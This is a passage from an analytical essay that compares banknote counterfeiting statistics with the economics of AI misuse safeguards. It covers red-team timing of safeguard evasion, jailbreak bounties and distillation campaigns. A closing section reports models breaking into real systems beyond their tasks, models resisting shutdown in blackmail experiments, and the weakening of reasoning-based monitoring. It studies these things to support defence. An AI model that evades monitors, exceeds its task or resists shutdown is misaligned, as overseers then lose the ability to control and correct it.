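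Between 1969 and 1979 the Bank replaced these notes with multicoloured ones. Each had a range of tints beneath its main colour, which counterfeiters could not easily reproduce on an offset press. Quercioli and Smith calculated how much the rate of passed counterfeits then fell.

| Note | Coloured version issued | Peak year for passed counterfeits | Fall in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | June 1970 | 1970 | 99% |
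| $10 | November 1971 | 1971 | 99% |
| $5 | December 1972 | 1973 | 99% |
| $50 | May 1975 | 1975 | 98% |
| $100 | May 1976 | 1976 | 93% |

The timing suggests that the new notes caused much of the fall. A police campaign would probably have affected every denomination at once, but the peaks came at different times over six years, each close to the arrival of that denomination's coloured note. The percentages may still overstate the effect. Counterfeiting comes in bursts, so a measurement that starts at a peak will usually show a fall, whatever the central bank does. Quercioli and Smith also describe the effect as temporary.

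### How Canada lost ground

Colour photocopiers arrived in the 1980s. The Bank responded with a foil patch that shifted from gold to green when the note was tilted, which no copier could reproduce. It took 16 years and millions of dollars to develop, and it protected notes of $20 and above for most of the 1990s.

This success made further spending look less urgent. Counterfeiting was fairly low in the mid-1990s, the government was cutting budgets, and some observers predicted that debit cards would replace cash. The Bank decided that buying security features from the banknote industry might be cheaper than inventing them. It planned to print its next series on a new material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The Bank instead issued the new $10 note on cotton paper in January 2001, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace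 the image that the plastic layer would have carried.

That year, very good copies of the older $100 note, with an imitation foil patch, began to appear in shops between Windsor and Montreal. More than 60,000 eventually turned up. By then, anyone with a computer and an inkjet printer could make a passable copy of a lower-value note. In 2004 the counterfeiting rate reached 601 parts per million (ppm) for the $20 note and 1,292 ppm for the $10 note, whose new design had been in use for only three years. The Bank counted 552,700 counterfeits of all kinds that year. Judging by its later figures, nearly 1.2 billion notes were in circulation, which puts the overall rate at about 470 ppm.

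Merchants reacted most strongly to the fake $100 notes. Some shops in the affected area put up signs refusing $100 notes, news reports spread the idea, and at the peak about 10 per cent of Canadian retailers had such signs. Yet CBC News' *Counterfeit money* (2004) reported that 77 per cent of the fakes seized in 2003 were $5, $10 or $20 notes. The counterfeiting rate for the $100 note was just under 300 ppm in 2001. If that was also the share of fakes among the notes customers offered, a shop that accepted every $100 note without checking it would have lost an average of three cents per note. The risk was certainly higher in some cities, but shops elsewhere were turning away thousands of genuine notes for each fake they avoided.

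Distrust can also outlast the notes that caused it. CTV News found a Toronto coffee shop that accepted a $100 note only if the customer had no alternative and a manager had inspected it. At the time, the Bank was describing counterfeiting rates as low.

### A ceiling instead of zero

The Bank adopted a new strategy in 2002. It issued $20, $50 and $100 notes in 2004 with a holographic stripe, a watermark and a colour-changing thread, and upgraded the $10 and $5 notes over the next two years. It showed the public each of the 2004 notes weeks or months before release, so that retailers could learn the features and manufacturers could adjust their machines. Its staff trained shop workers and gave prosecutors evidence about the harm counterfeiting does, for use in sentencing. In 2007 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, set up special counterfeiting teams in Toronto,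 Montreal and Vancouver.

The number of counterfeits found in circulation fell by almost half between 2004 and 2006, to 287,088, or 221 ppm. The share of shops with signs refusing the $100 note fell to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* set a target of fewer than 100 ppm by 2009. The Bank later lowered this limit to 30 ppm, or about 90,000 counterfeits a year with today's 3 billion notes.

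With a ceiling, the Bank can tell when counterfeiting has become serious enough to need a response. A target of zero would have made every year a failure and given the Bank no way to judge how much to spend. Both of the Bank's ceilings were well below the rate at which merchants had lost confidence in the $100 note. AI developers could set similar limits for kinds of misuse in which each success does limited harm, but they would first need a reliable count of successful misuse, for instance from the random samples of past traffic suggested earlier.

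### Polymer notes and the return of the printing press

In 2011 the Bank began issuing polymer (plastic) notes. According to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*, the counterfeiting rate for these notes was 0.56 ppm when they made up 75 per cent of circulation. That amounts to roughly 1,000 counterfeits a year. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026) lists 62,418 passed counterfeits in 2014 and 16,445 in 2015, so nearly all the counterfeits in those years must have been copies of paper notes.

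The overall rate has stayed far below the 30 ppm ceiling since then. Canadian Coin News' *Bank of Canada eyeing transition to digital currency* (2018) gives a rate of 11 ppm for 2017, Currency News gives 7 ppm for 2023, and the Bank of Canada's *Currency* gives 9 ppm for 2024.

| Year | Passed counterfeits | Rate (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | about 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
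| 2017 | 22,794 | 11 |
| 2023 | 17,043 | 7 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 | 42,204 | about 14 |

The last rate in the table is an estimate based on the latest RCMP count and a circulation of 3 billion notes. Passed counterfeits nearly doubled in 2025, and seizures more than tripled to 154,622. Organised groups with professional equipment have evidently returned. Police recorded 65 counterfeits from offset presses in 2015 and, according to provisional figures, 111,077 in 2025, or about 60 per cent of the total.

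Police intercepted almost four-fifths of the counterfeits recorded in 2025, so the public saw relatively few of them. In CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026), an RCMP spokesperson said the increase appeared to be continuing and that other countries had reported similar increases linked to better printing technology. Canada's rate is no longer stable, though it is still low compared with its past rates.

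### How home printers changed American counterfeiting

In the United States, the biggest change was in who made counterfeits. From 1970 to 1985, police seized about 90 per cent of known counterfeit money before anyone accepted it, but that share fell to about 20 per cent between 2000 and 2007.

Quercioli and Smith think the main cause was cheap digital printing, which spread quickly. Counterfeiters had used digital methods for 4 per cent of the passed counterfeit $10 notes in 1995 and 85 per cent in 1998. The ratio of seized to passed counterfeits fell by 80 per cent for the $5, $10 and $20 notes in those years. The National Research Council reports that digital methods accounted for less than 1 per cent of all counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 per cent, by value, in 2005.

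People who print a few notes at home leave no stockpile for police to find, but the Secret Service did adapt to some extent. In the 2001 fiscal year, 93 per cent of the counterfeiting operations that it and other police forces shut down used digital methods, up from fewer than 20 per cent in 1995. However, closing a home operation takes far fewer notes off the market than closing a printing plant.

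Passed counterfeits rose by about 75 per cent relative to currency in circulation between 1970 and the mid-2000s. Seizures fell so steeply that total known counterfeits, measured the same way, must have fallen by well over half. Police who judged their success by the total would have seen a great improvement while the public was losing more.

AI oversight could face a similar shift. A developer might be good at investigating a few large groups that misuse its models, but investigations would achieve less if easily shared methods let thousands of individuals do the same on a small scale. Automatic checks on every request would then matter more.

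### From one fake in 10,000 to one in 40,000

The United States issued a more secure $100 note in 1996 and began another round of redesigns in 2003. The Treasury estimated that one note in 10,000 was counterfeit in 2005. For the 2023 fiscal year, Judson estimates that probably about one in 80,000 notes in domestic circulation was counterfeit, and at most one in 40,000.

The estimate combines two sources. The Federal Reserve records how many counterfeits it finds among the notes it processes, but this understates the total because shops and commercial banks have already removed many fakes. The Secret Service records the value passed in a year, the $102 million mentioned earlier. To convert this yearly total into the amount circulating at any moment, Judson needs to know how long a fake lasts. If it lasts a month, about $8.5 million is in circulation, and if it lasts three months, about $25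 million. Secret Service investigations suggest that a counterfeit rarely survives more than a couple of transactions, so Judson favours a figure near the lower end.

The headline figures probably overstate the improvement since 2005, because part of it comes from greater confidence that fakes don't last long. Two measures that don't depend on how long fakes last also improved, but by less. The Federal Reserve found 21 counterfeits per million $100 notes in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. The value of passed counterfeits grew about 2.5 times between the early 2000s and 2023, while the currency in circulation more than quadrupled, so losses fell by about 40 per cent as a share of currency.

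The loss from counterfeits in 2023 was about 30 cents per US resident, less than a hundredth of the losses from credit card fraud. Most counterfeits of $20 and below are crude, as the earlier figures on quality showed, and Judson writes that people would catch them with very little care. Some retailers can detect fakes but tell their staff not to confront customers, because a fight could cost far more than a bad note. Better security features can do little in shops with that policy.

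### Which change deserves the credit?

The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that the authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeits that year, 20 per cent fewer than in 2024. Most had no security features or only very poor imitations of them. The rate fell from 18 to 14 counterfeits per million genuine banknotes. Mitchell notes in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* that this fall reversed a rise that began in 2021.

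Policing is a more likely explanation for the sudden fall in 2025 than a new design, because the current series of euro notes dates from 2013. Reid's *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* describes the arrest in August 2024 of a printer in Naples. Italian police believed he had produced 27 per cent of the counterfeit euros withdrawn in 2023. If they were right, his arrest alone could account for the whole fall, although nobody has shown that it did.

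In Canada, the new notes, police work, tougher sentencing and retailer training came within a few years of one another. The Bank attributed the fall after 2004 mainly to the new notes and to police closing down counterfeiting operations. It had no similar country without these changes for comparison, so its figures can't show how much each contributed.

Counts of counterfeits by series offer a partial test of the new features, because police and courts pursue counterfeiters whichever notes they copy. At the end of 2006, about 87 per cent of the notes in active circulation, excluding the newly upgraded $5, came from the new series. Yet nearly three-quarters of counterfeits were copies of older series. Relative to the number of genuine notes, counterfeiters were copying the old designs roughly 20 times as often. This ratio is approximate because more old notes were in use earlier in the year,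 but it is too large to dismiss. The new features clearly steered counterfeiters away from the notes that had them. Some counterfeiters may have switched to old notes instead of giving up, so the ratio doesn't show how much counterfeiting the redesign prevented.

Falling cash use could also reduce counterfeiting, since each cash payment is an opportunity to pass a fake. It may have done so in Canada over the long run. But Felt, Chernesky and Welte (2025) found in *2024 Methods-of-Payment survey report* that Canadians' use of cash had not changed since 2020, so falling cash use can't explain changes in the counterfeiting rate since then.

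### What parts per million leaves out

Reid argues that ppm makes counterfeiting look rarer than it is for people who use cash. The measure divides counterfeits by all the genuine notes in circulation, but studies by the British, European and Australian central banks suggest that only about 20 per cent of notes are in use for everyday payments. People hoard most of the rest or hold them abroad. If counterfeits circulate only among the notes in everyday use, the rate among those notes is five times the official one. For the euro in 2025, that would be 70 ppm instead of 14.

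Hoarding can also distort the trend in the counterfeiting rate. Canada recorded almost the same number of passed counterfeits in 2017 and 2024, but the official rate fell from 11 to 9 ppm because there were 600 million more notes in circulation. If people kept most of the extra notes at home, the risk in shops did not fall. Part of the apparent improvement in the United States may have the same cause, since demand for cash rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic.

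The measure also omits seized counterfeits, even though a large seizure can reveal a serious threat. In 2019 the authorities removed 453,000 counterfeit Bank of England notes from circulation and seized another 536,000, after police shut down a gang that printed high-quality copies of the paper £20 note. The measure counts each counterfeit only once, even if it passes through several hands.

The ppm rate can also overstate a shopper's risk, because it counts all the fakes found in a year, while the risk depends on the share in circulation on the day. If a counterfeit euro lasts about a month, as Judson believes a counterfeit dollar does, the 70 ppm among notes in everyday use becomes about 6 ppm at any moment, or one note in 170,000. The official rate may therefore not understate the risk per payment.

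Estimates from different sources can disagree widely. In 2006 the National Research Council published an industry estimate of 1,000 ppm for Canada, more than twice the peak implied by the Bank's own figures. The same source gave 5 ppm for the United States, where the Treasury's estimate of one note in 10,000 equals 100 ppm. Changes within one country's series are more informative than comparisons between countries, as long as cash use stays fairly steady.

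An AI developer that reported misuse per million requests would have the same problem with its denominator. If it gained millions of new users who asked only for recipes, its rate would fall even if its safeguards had not improved. Dividing by the number of requests on dangerous subjects would better measure how well the safeguards work.

### Old notes that remain valid

A new security feature protects only the notes that carry it. As long as shops accept the old design, a counterfeiter can copy that instead, and people may check it less well because they seldom see it. In 2002 and 2003, Canada had a burst of counterfeits of a series that had almost disappeared from circulation. Moxley and colleagues concluded that withdrawing old notes quickly is essential but not enough, and that the Bank of Canada should also discourage people from spending them.

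The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that Jamaica's central bank found 69 counterfeits of its new polymer notes in 2025, but three times as many of its older cotton notes.

Britain has gone further by ending the legal tender status of its paper notes. Their owners can still exchange them at the Bank of England, but shops have no reason to accept them. In July 2024, 395 million of these notes were still outstanding.

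Older AI models can create a similar gap. If a developer strengthens the safeguards on its newest model but still offers a nearly equivalent older one with weaker safeguards, evaders can use the older one. The developer can close this gap by retiring the older model or upgrading its safeguards, unless it has published the weights.

### Redesign as maintenance

Counterfeiters can copy every note in these currencies, yet fakes are rare enough that most people hardly think about them. In a recent survey, more than 95 per cent of Canadians were confident that their notes were genuine. Keeping counterfeiting this low takes repeated work, and Canada's experience in the 1990s shows that it can rise when a central bank cuts spending because counterfeiting has been low for a few years.

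Moxley and colleagues concluded that preventing a surge in counterfeiting is easier than ending one. Developing a new banknote series takes years, while counterfeiting can rise within months. They recommended continuous research, regular monitoring and a contingency plan for sudden surges. They also expected the Bank to issue new series more often than in the past.

The polymer notes followed in 2011, ten years after the first notes of the previous series. The Bank of Canada is still replacing its designs. It unveiled a new $20 note in September 2026 and plans to issue it in early 2027 (Bank of Canada, 2026). A new $5 note will follow soon after, according to the Bank's *Annual Report 2025*. Work on the security features of the $50 and $100 notes has only begun, although counterfeiters passed the $100 note most often in 2025.

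## Measuring what it costs people to misuse a guarded AI system

Successful misuse of an AI model is harder to count than counterfeit banknotes, because people who get forbidden help have little reason to tell anyone. But a developer can pay people to attack its safeguards and record how long they take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn those times into an estimate of the harm a guarded model would do.

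A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route, and that its safeguards and response plan keep this risk below the threshold. The developer also has to commit to keeping both in place.

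### Timing paid testers

Experts on the danger first write a set of harmful requests covering the steps a real evader would want help with. Testers then try to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after a given number of hours.

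The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as good at evasion as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with proven skill, paying them a bonus for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from a reassuring result. The developer also runs a public competition that pays only for success.

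Testers may use anything a novice could find or buy, and they may start with whichever requests look easiest. A real evader has to get answers in the order the project needs them, so the test probably overstates the risk a little. The safeguard developers don't see the requests beforehand, because they might otherwise defend against little else.

The test also has to reflect how quickly the developer fixes its safeguards. In the hypothetical case, it updates them every 24 hours to block any evasion it has discovered. A tester with a reusable evasion could finish all the requests in an afternoon, before the next update, but a novice on a long project would have to try out each answer before asking for more, and could use only about three a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

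### Adding the cost of bans

Testers whose accounts were banned would spend much of their time opening new ones and less of it looking for weaknesses in the other safeguards. In the main test, the system therefore notifies testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To determine the size of the penalty, a separate group of testers tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save a criminal.

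Suppose a tester fulfils 20 requests in 30 hours and would have lost five accounts in that time. If replacing an account takes eight hours, the tester's curve shows 20 requests after 70 hours, and 40 of those hours come from the estimate for replacing accounts. If criminals can buy accounts in bulk, a replacement might take only minutes, and the true total would be close to 30 hours.

### From hours to expected harm

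Extra hours reduce harm only if they make people give up. To estimate how many do, Clymer and colleagues combine the testers' curves with several estimates from experts:

- *a* is the number of attempts that novices make in a year.
- *D* is the average damage if an attempt succeeds.
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, as a probability distribution.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends *t* hours on it.

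The chance of success has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an unguarded assistant and p_post with a guarded one. The harm that the guarded assistant adds, U, is the expected yearly harm with it minus the expected yearly harm without it:

U = R_post − R_none  (1)

To find the harm without the assistant, take the chance of success for each amount of time, weight it by the share of novices who would spend that long, and add up the results. Then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

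R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt  (2)

The harm with the guarded assistant uses the same formula with a different success curve:

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt  (3)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The published version of equation 2 has p_pre where p_none belongs. This is evidently a slip, since the paper defines p_none for this purpose but doesn't use it in the equations.

The last equation brings in the testers' results. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per hour with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) the total extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards:

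p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)  (4)

A novice who has received r answers is equally likely to succeed with either assistant, but getting those answers takes E(r) more hours with the guarded one.

### A worked example

Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers, and a novice with an unguarded assistant would make one request an hour. The project succeeds once the novice has all 100 answers and fails if he or she gives up sooner. Willingness to spend time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours, so the share of novices who would spend at least t hours is

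e^(−t/100)

Without safeguards, the project takes 100 hours, and 37 per cent of novices persist to the end. If the safeguards add two hours to each request, the project takes 300 hours and only 5 per cent persist.

Now suppose that a novice can find a reusable evasion in 20 hours, after which the safeguards cause no further delay. The project then takes 120 hours in total, and 30 per cent persist. If someone publishes the method, novices no longer need to spend 20 hours finding it, and the share who persist returns to 37 per cent.

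To estimate harm from these shares, suppose also that novices make 20 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and the project would take 400 hours without the assistant.

| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 400 | 1.8% | $0.4m | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 100 | 37% | $7.4m | $7.0m |
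| Two extra hours per request | 300 | 5% | $1.0m | $0.6m |
| Reusable evasion found in 20 hours | 120 | 30% | $6.0m | $5.7m |

If the threshold were $1 million of added harm a year, the developer could release the guarded assistant but would have to act once the reusable evasion appeared. Harm would stay within the threshold only if the safeguards added about 1.7 hours to each request.

The misprint in equation 2 would greatly change this result. With p_pre, the harm without the assistant would be $7.4 million a year, and the guarded assistant would seem to prevent $6.4 million of it.

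An average delay can also mislead. If half of novices get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 400 extra hours, the average delay is 200 hours, but 19 per cent persist, compared with 5 per cent if every novice needed 200 extra hours. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the full distribution of testers' results. A developer that published only its testers' average time would hide the fastest evaders, who matter most.

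### Ten minutes and seven hours

Government testers have measured part of this effort on real models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time an expert needed to find a reusable way around a model's safeguards against biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later, which is the fortyfold increase mentioned at the start.

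Progress against one kind of misuse doesn't guarantee progress against others. Davies, who works at the Institute, puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

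In the worked example, adding seven hours to a 100-hour project would reduce the share of novices who persist only from 37 to 34 per cent. But the Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. If novices needed 20 times as long, or 140 hours, only 9 per cent would persist. Timing some novices as well as experts would show which figure is closer, and would matter as much to the estimate of harm as another large increase in the time experts need.

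### Bounties as prices

Time is an awkward measure when an evader can pay someone else to do the work. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore also offers cash for evasion methods. If a method is for sale on a black market for less than a novice might conceivably spend, the developer buys it and fixes the weakness.

A bounty gives some idea of what evasion costs. If a developer offers $20,000 for a reusable evasion and someone claims the money within a day, the safeguards are probably too weak to stop a novice with $30,000. If nobody claims it for months, finding an evasion may cost skilled people more than $20,000, or they may distrust the developer or have had a better offer.

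When the developer buys evasions, they also become more expensive for everyone else, because each purchase takes a cheap one off the market. But the finder can sell the same method many times. They could make $50,000 by selling it to a hundred people at $500 each, well above a $20,000 bounty, and still claim the bounty afterwards. The developer would then learn of the evasion only after a hundred people had it.

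The price of misusing a guarded system differs greatly between companies. In the FAR.AI tests described earlier, the two expensive targets were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two cheap ones were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a price of only $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. Every weakness the testers found was of a known type with an existing defence, so the developers of the cheaper targets could have raised the price without inventing new defences.

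### One month to respond

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Safeguards can weaken after release, because many more people look for ways round them and some publish what they find, so the developer keeps testing the assistant for as long as it is in use. Testers may spend months trying to get round the safeguards, follow what people post online and buy methods that novices could afford. If their results suggest that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access to the assistant.

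Clymer and colleagues arbitrarily chose one month to represent the time a real developer would need to act. They then simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, novices begin projects at random times, and on a certain day a reusable evasion makes the guarded assistant as helpful as an unguarded one. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because the novices still have to finish their projects. In the example they ran, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that acted within one month would have plenty of time.

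The time a developer has to respond depends on how quickly evaders work. Suppose the novices in the worked example spend 10 hours a week on their projects, and the developer responds four weeks after the safeguards fail. Each novice can get another 40 answers in that time, so only those who already had at least 60 will finish. If they work 40 hours a week, even someone who starts from nothing will finish in two and a half weeks, before the developer responds.

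Two assumptions behind the three-month figure may be too optimistic. The simulation keeps the number of attempts the same after the evasion appears, but a widely publicised method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The developer's month also starts only when its testers discover the problem. A small group that kept its method secret could use it for much longer, although a secret method would do less harm than one available to everyone.

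### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats time as the only thing that matters, so it ignores evaders who give up out of fear or frustration. Developers can choose values that make the estimate err on the side of caution, but if they are too cautious about everything, the estimate may raise false alarms and lead to needless restrictions.

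How much time people are willing to spend is probably the hardest input to estimate, and the results depend heavily on it. If novices in the worked example were willing to spend an average of 300 hours instead of 100, the same safeguards would cut the share who persist from 72 to 37 per cent, instead of from 37 to 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of novices would never give up, no delay could bring the share below 5 per cent. Surveys of experts can provide an estimate of how much time novices would spend, but can't verify it.

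The safety case also covers only novices. A trained specialist may need fewer answers, and a well-funded group can hire people to find evasions, so either may behave differently from the people in the model. In counterfeiting terms, the method estimates how a safeguard affects opportunists and petty criminals, and leaves professionals and governments to other defences. It also compares the guarded assistant with having no assistant, although some evaders could download an unguarded model instead.

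The method works worst when a few answers are enough to do serious harm. If a project needs only five answers, adding two hours to each reduces the share of novices who persist from 95 to 86 per cent. The safeguards would have to add 59 hours to every request to reduce it to 5 per cent. With the two-hour delay, the whole project would take 15 hours, so the developer would have almost no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving dangers as an open problem. They also expect difficulty with dangers that have many possible routes, because no set of test requests is likely to cover every route.

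### A campaign of 151 million exchanges

Some misuse needs far more than 100 answers. Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. This is legitimate if the larger model's owner agrees, but a rival can use it to copy abilities that took years and a lot of computing power to develop. Copying those abilities takes hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, so even a small cost per exchange adds up.

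Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese AI companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a later campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. That campaign made over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak it made nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

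Few of these exchanges would have looked suspicious individually, since the campaign mostly sought help with coding and other long tasks. Anthropic explained in February that it recognises such campaigns by huge numbers of similar requests, aimed at a few valuable abilities, from accounts that share payment methods or act at the same time. Its staff then use technical data about the requests to identify the organisation behind them. Spreading the work over more accounts makes each one look more normal but gives investigators more accounts to link.

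Banning accounts did not stop the campaign. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group. The company had faced the same problem in February with a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. In the break-even model, an operator who is caught therefore loses only the price of another account.

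Anthropic therefore tries to make evasion more expensive in other ways. Staff try to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so they can act against all of them together. Users of accounts that show signs of abuse may have to verify their identity, which makes replacement accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic also reduced what a copier gains from each exchange. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full text for training another model, and later changes make the full text harder to extract.

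In October, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the reduction was in the reasoning text that copiers extracted. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent.

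A reduction of this size is valuable even though copying continues. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's yielded 90 per cent less, its operators would gain as much as they once did from 15 million exchanges, which is close to the total for all three companies in February. If it yielded 99 per cent less, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges. That might still be worth having, since Anthropic's research found that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

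The figures come from a company that competes with those it accuses, and they exclude any copying it failed to recognise. They also describe the period just after the defences changed, before copiers had much time to adapt. One copier had already sent more than 12,000 trial requests looking for a way to obtain Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the copier used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign.

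Stronger safeguards did make at least one company change its plans. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the model's safeguards made the results worse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

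## When the AI system itself is the evader

A model that evades its own overseers earns no money and cannot be imprisoned, so it is less clear what would discourage it than what would discourage a company such as Zhipu. The break-even condition still has a gain G, a cost per attempt c, a set-up cost F and a loss L when a check catches the evader. But a developer has to work out what each could mean for a model, and L may be zero.

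### What evasion costs a model

When an AI system evades oversight, often all it gains is finishing its task. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor security around the tests and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

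A model with such a narrow aim loses mainly effort by evading oversight. An agent has limited time and computing power, and the steps it uses to get round a restriction can't also go towards its task. Models have also tended to need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor can read it, but that need is weakening. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

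Evasion can also prevent a model from finishing its task, if a monitor blocks the act and ends the session. Being caught has longer-term effects too, because the developer can close the gap the model used and watch for similar acts, and may even retrain or withdraw the model. But these later effects won't deter a model whose goals don't extend beyond the present task.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to a model and an attempt at evasion costs 10. If a failed attempt costs nothing more, evasion pays until the check catches 90 per cent of attempts, as with the ticket machine that returns rejected notes. Now suppose the model could instead report honestly that it can't finish the task, and that its training has made this worth 60. If it gets nothing when a check catches it, evasion pays only if

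(1 − d) × 100 − 10 > 60

so a detection rate above 30 per cent is enough to make honesty the better choice. Nobody can read such values off a real model, but the example suggests a cheap way to discourage evasion: reward models for admitting failure.

### What deterrence would need

The threat of retraining or withdrawal can deter a model only if the model values what it would lose, expects to be caught, and gives weight to what happens after the present task. Human offenders usually meet all three conditions to some degree, but it is far from clear that current models do.

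Some evidence suggests that models can act as if they value staying in operation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models in earlier blackmail experiments were trying to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios were invented, and the models may have been imitating stories instead of pursuing a stable aim. The experiments also suggest that deterrence can backfire, because the prospect of a shutdown gave the models a reason to fight back instead of making them obey.

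Models can certainly take into account that they might be observed, since they often suspect they are being tested. There is much less evidence that they look beyond the present task, and Anthropic's diagnosis of narrow-mindedness suggests that they don't. Each copy of a model also normally starts a new conversation without remembering the last one. A burglar may become more careful after hearing about a friend's arrest, but a copy of a model usually cannot learn that a monitor caught another copy yesterday.

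A model that met all three conditions would have lasting aims and plan to protect them, which is close to the kind of model developers most want to avoid building. If threats started to work well, that would therefore be a worrying sign.

Developers can instead try to catch evasion before much harm accumulates. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes stopping an agent before it can cause harm as a core purpose of monitors. This doesn't require the model to value anything, expect detection or think ahead, because the expected number of successes before the first detection is still (1 − d)/d whether or not the evader fears punishment. The approach depends on harm building up over many acts, a monitor having some chance of noticing each one, and the developer correcting the problem quickly.

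### Thousands of copies

A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once. If one copy finds a way to evade oversight, other copies with similar tasks may find it independently. By contrast, a human evader has to publish or sell a reusable method before others can use it.

The hacking tests show some of this similarity. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026).

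But copies don't always behave alike, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences can add up over a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, mentioned at the start. At that rate, a tester who ran the model once would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times would have had about a 10 per cent chance.

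Large numbers can help a monitor for the same reason. If it catches each attempt independently with probability d, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ

At a detection rate of only 1 per cent, the probability that every attempt goes unnoticed is 37 per cent for 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. But if the monitor cannot detect that kind of act, it will miss all 1,000.

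A developer usually can't tell in advance which of these situations applies. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the monitor catches nothing, and that otherwise it catches 1.25 per cent of attempts. Its average detection rate is still 1 per cent.

| Attempts | Chance that all go unnoticed if each has an independent 1% chance of detection | Chance that all go unnoticed if the monitor may be blind |
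|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 20% |

Up to 100 attempts, the chance of noticing nothing is much the same whether or not the monitor may be blind. After 1,000, it is nearly 5,000 times as high if the monitor may be blind. A clean record over a million acts is therefore little evidence about acts the monitor can't recognise. The developer needs a different kind of check, because a single cause can make any number of similar layers fail together.

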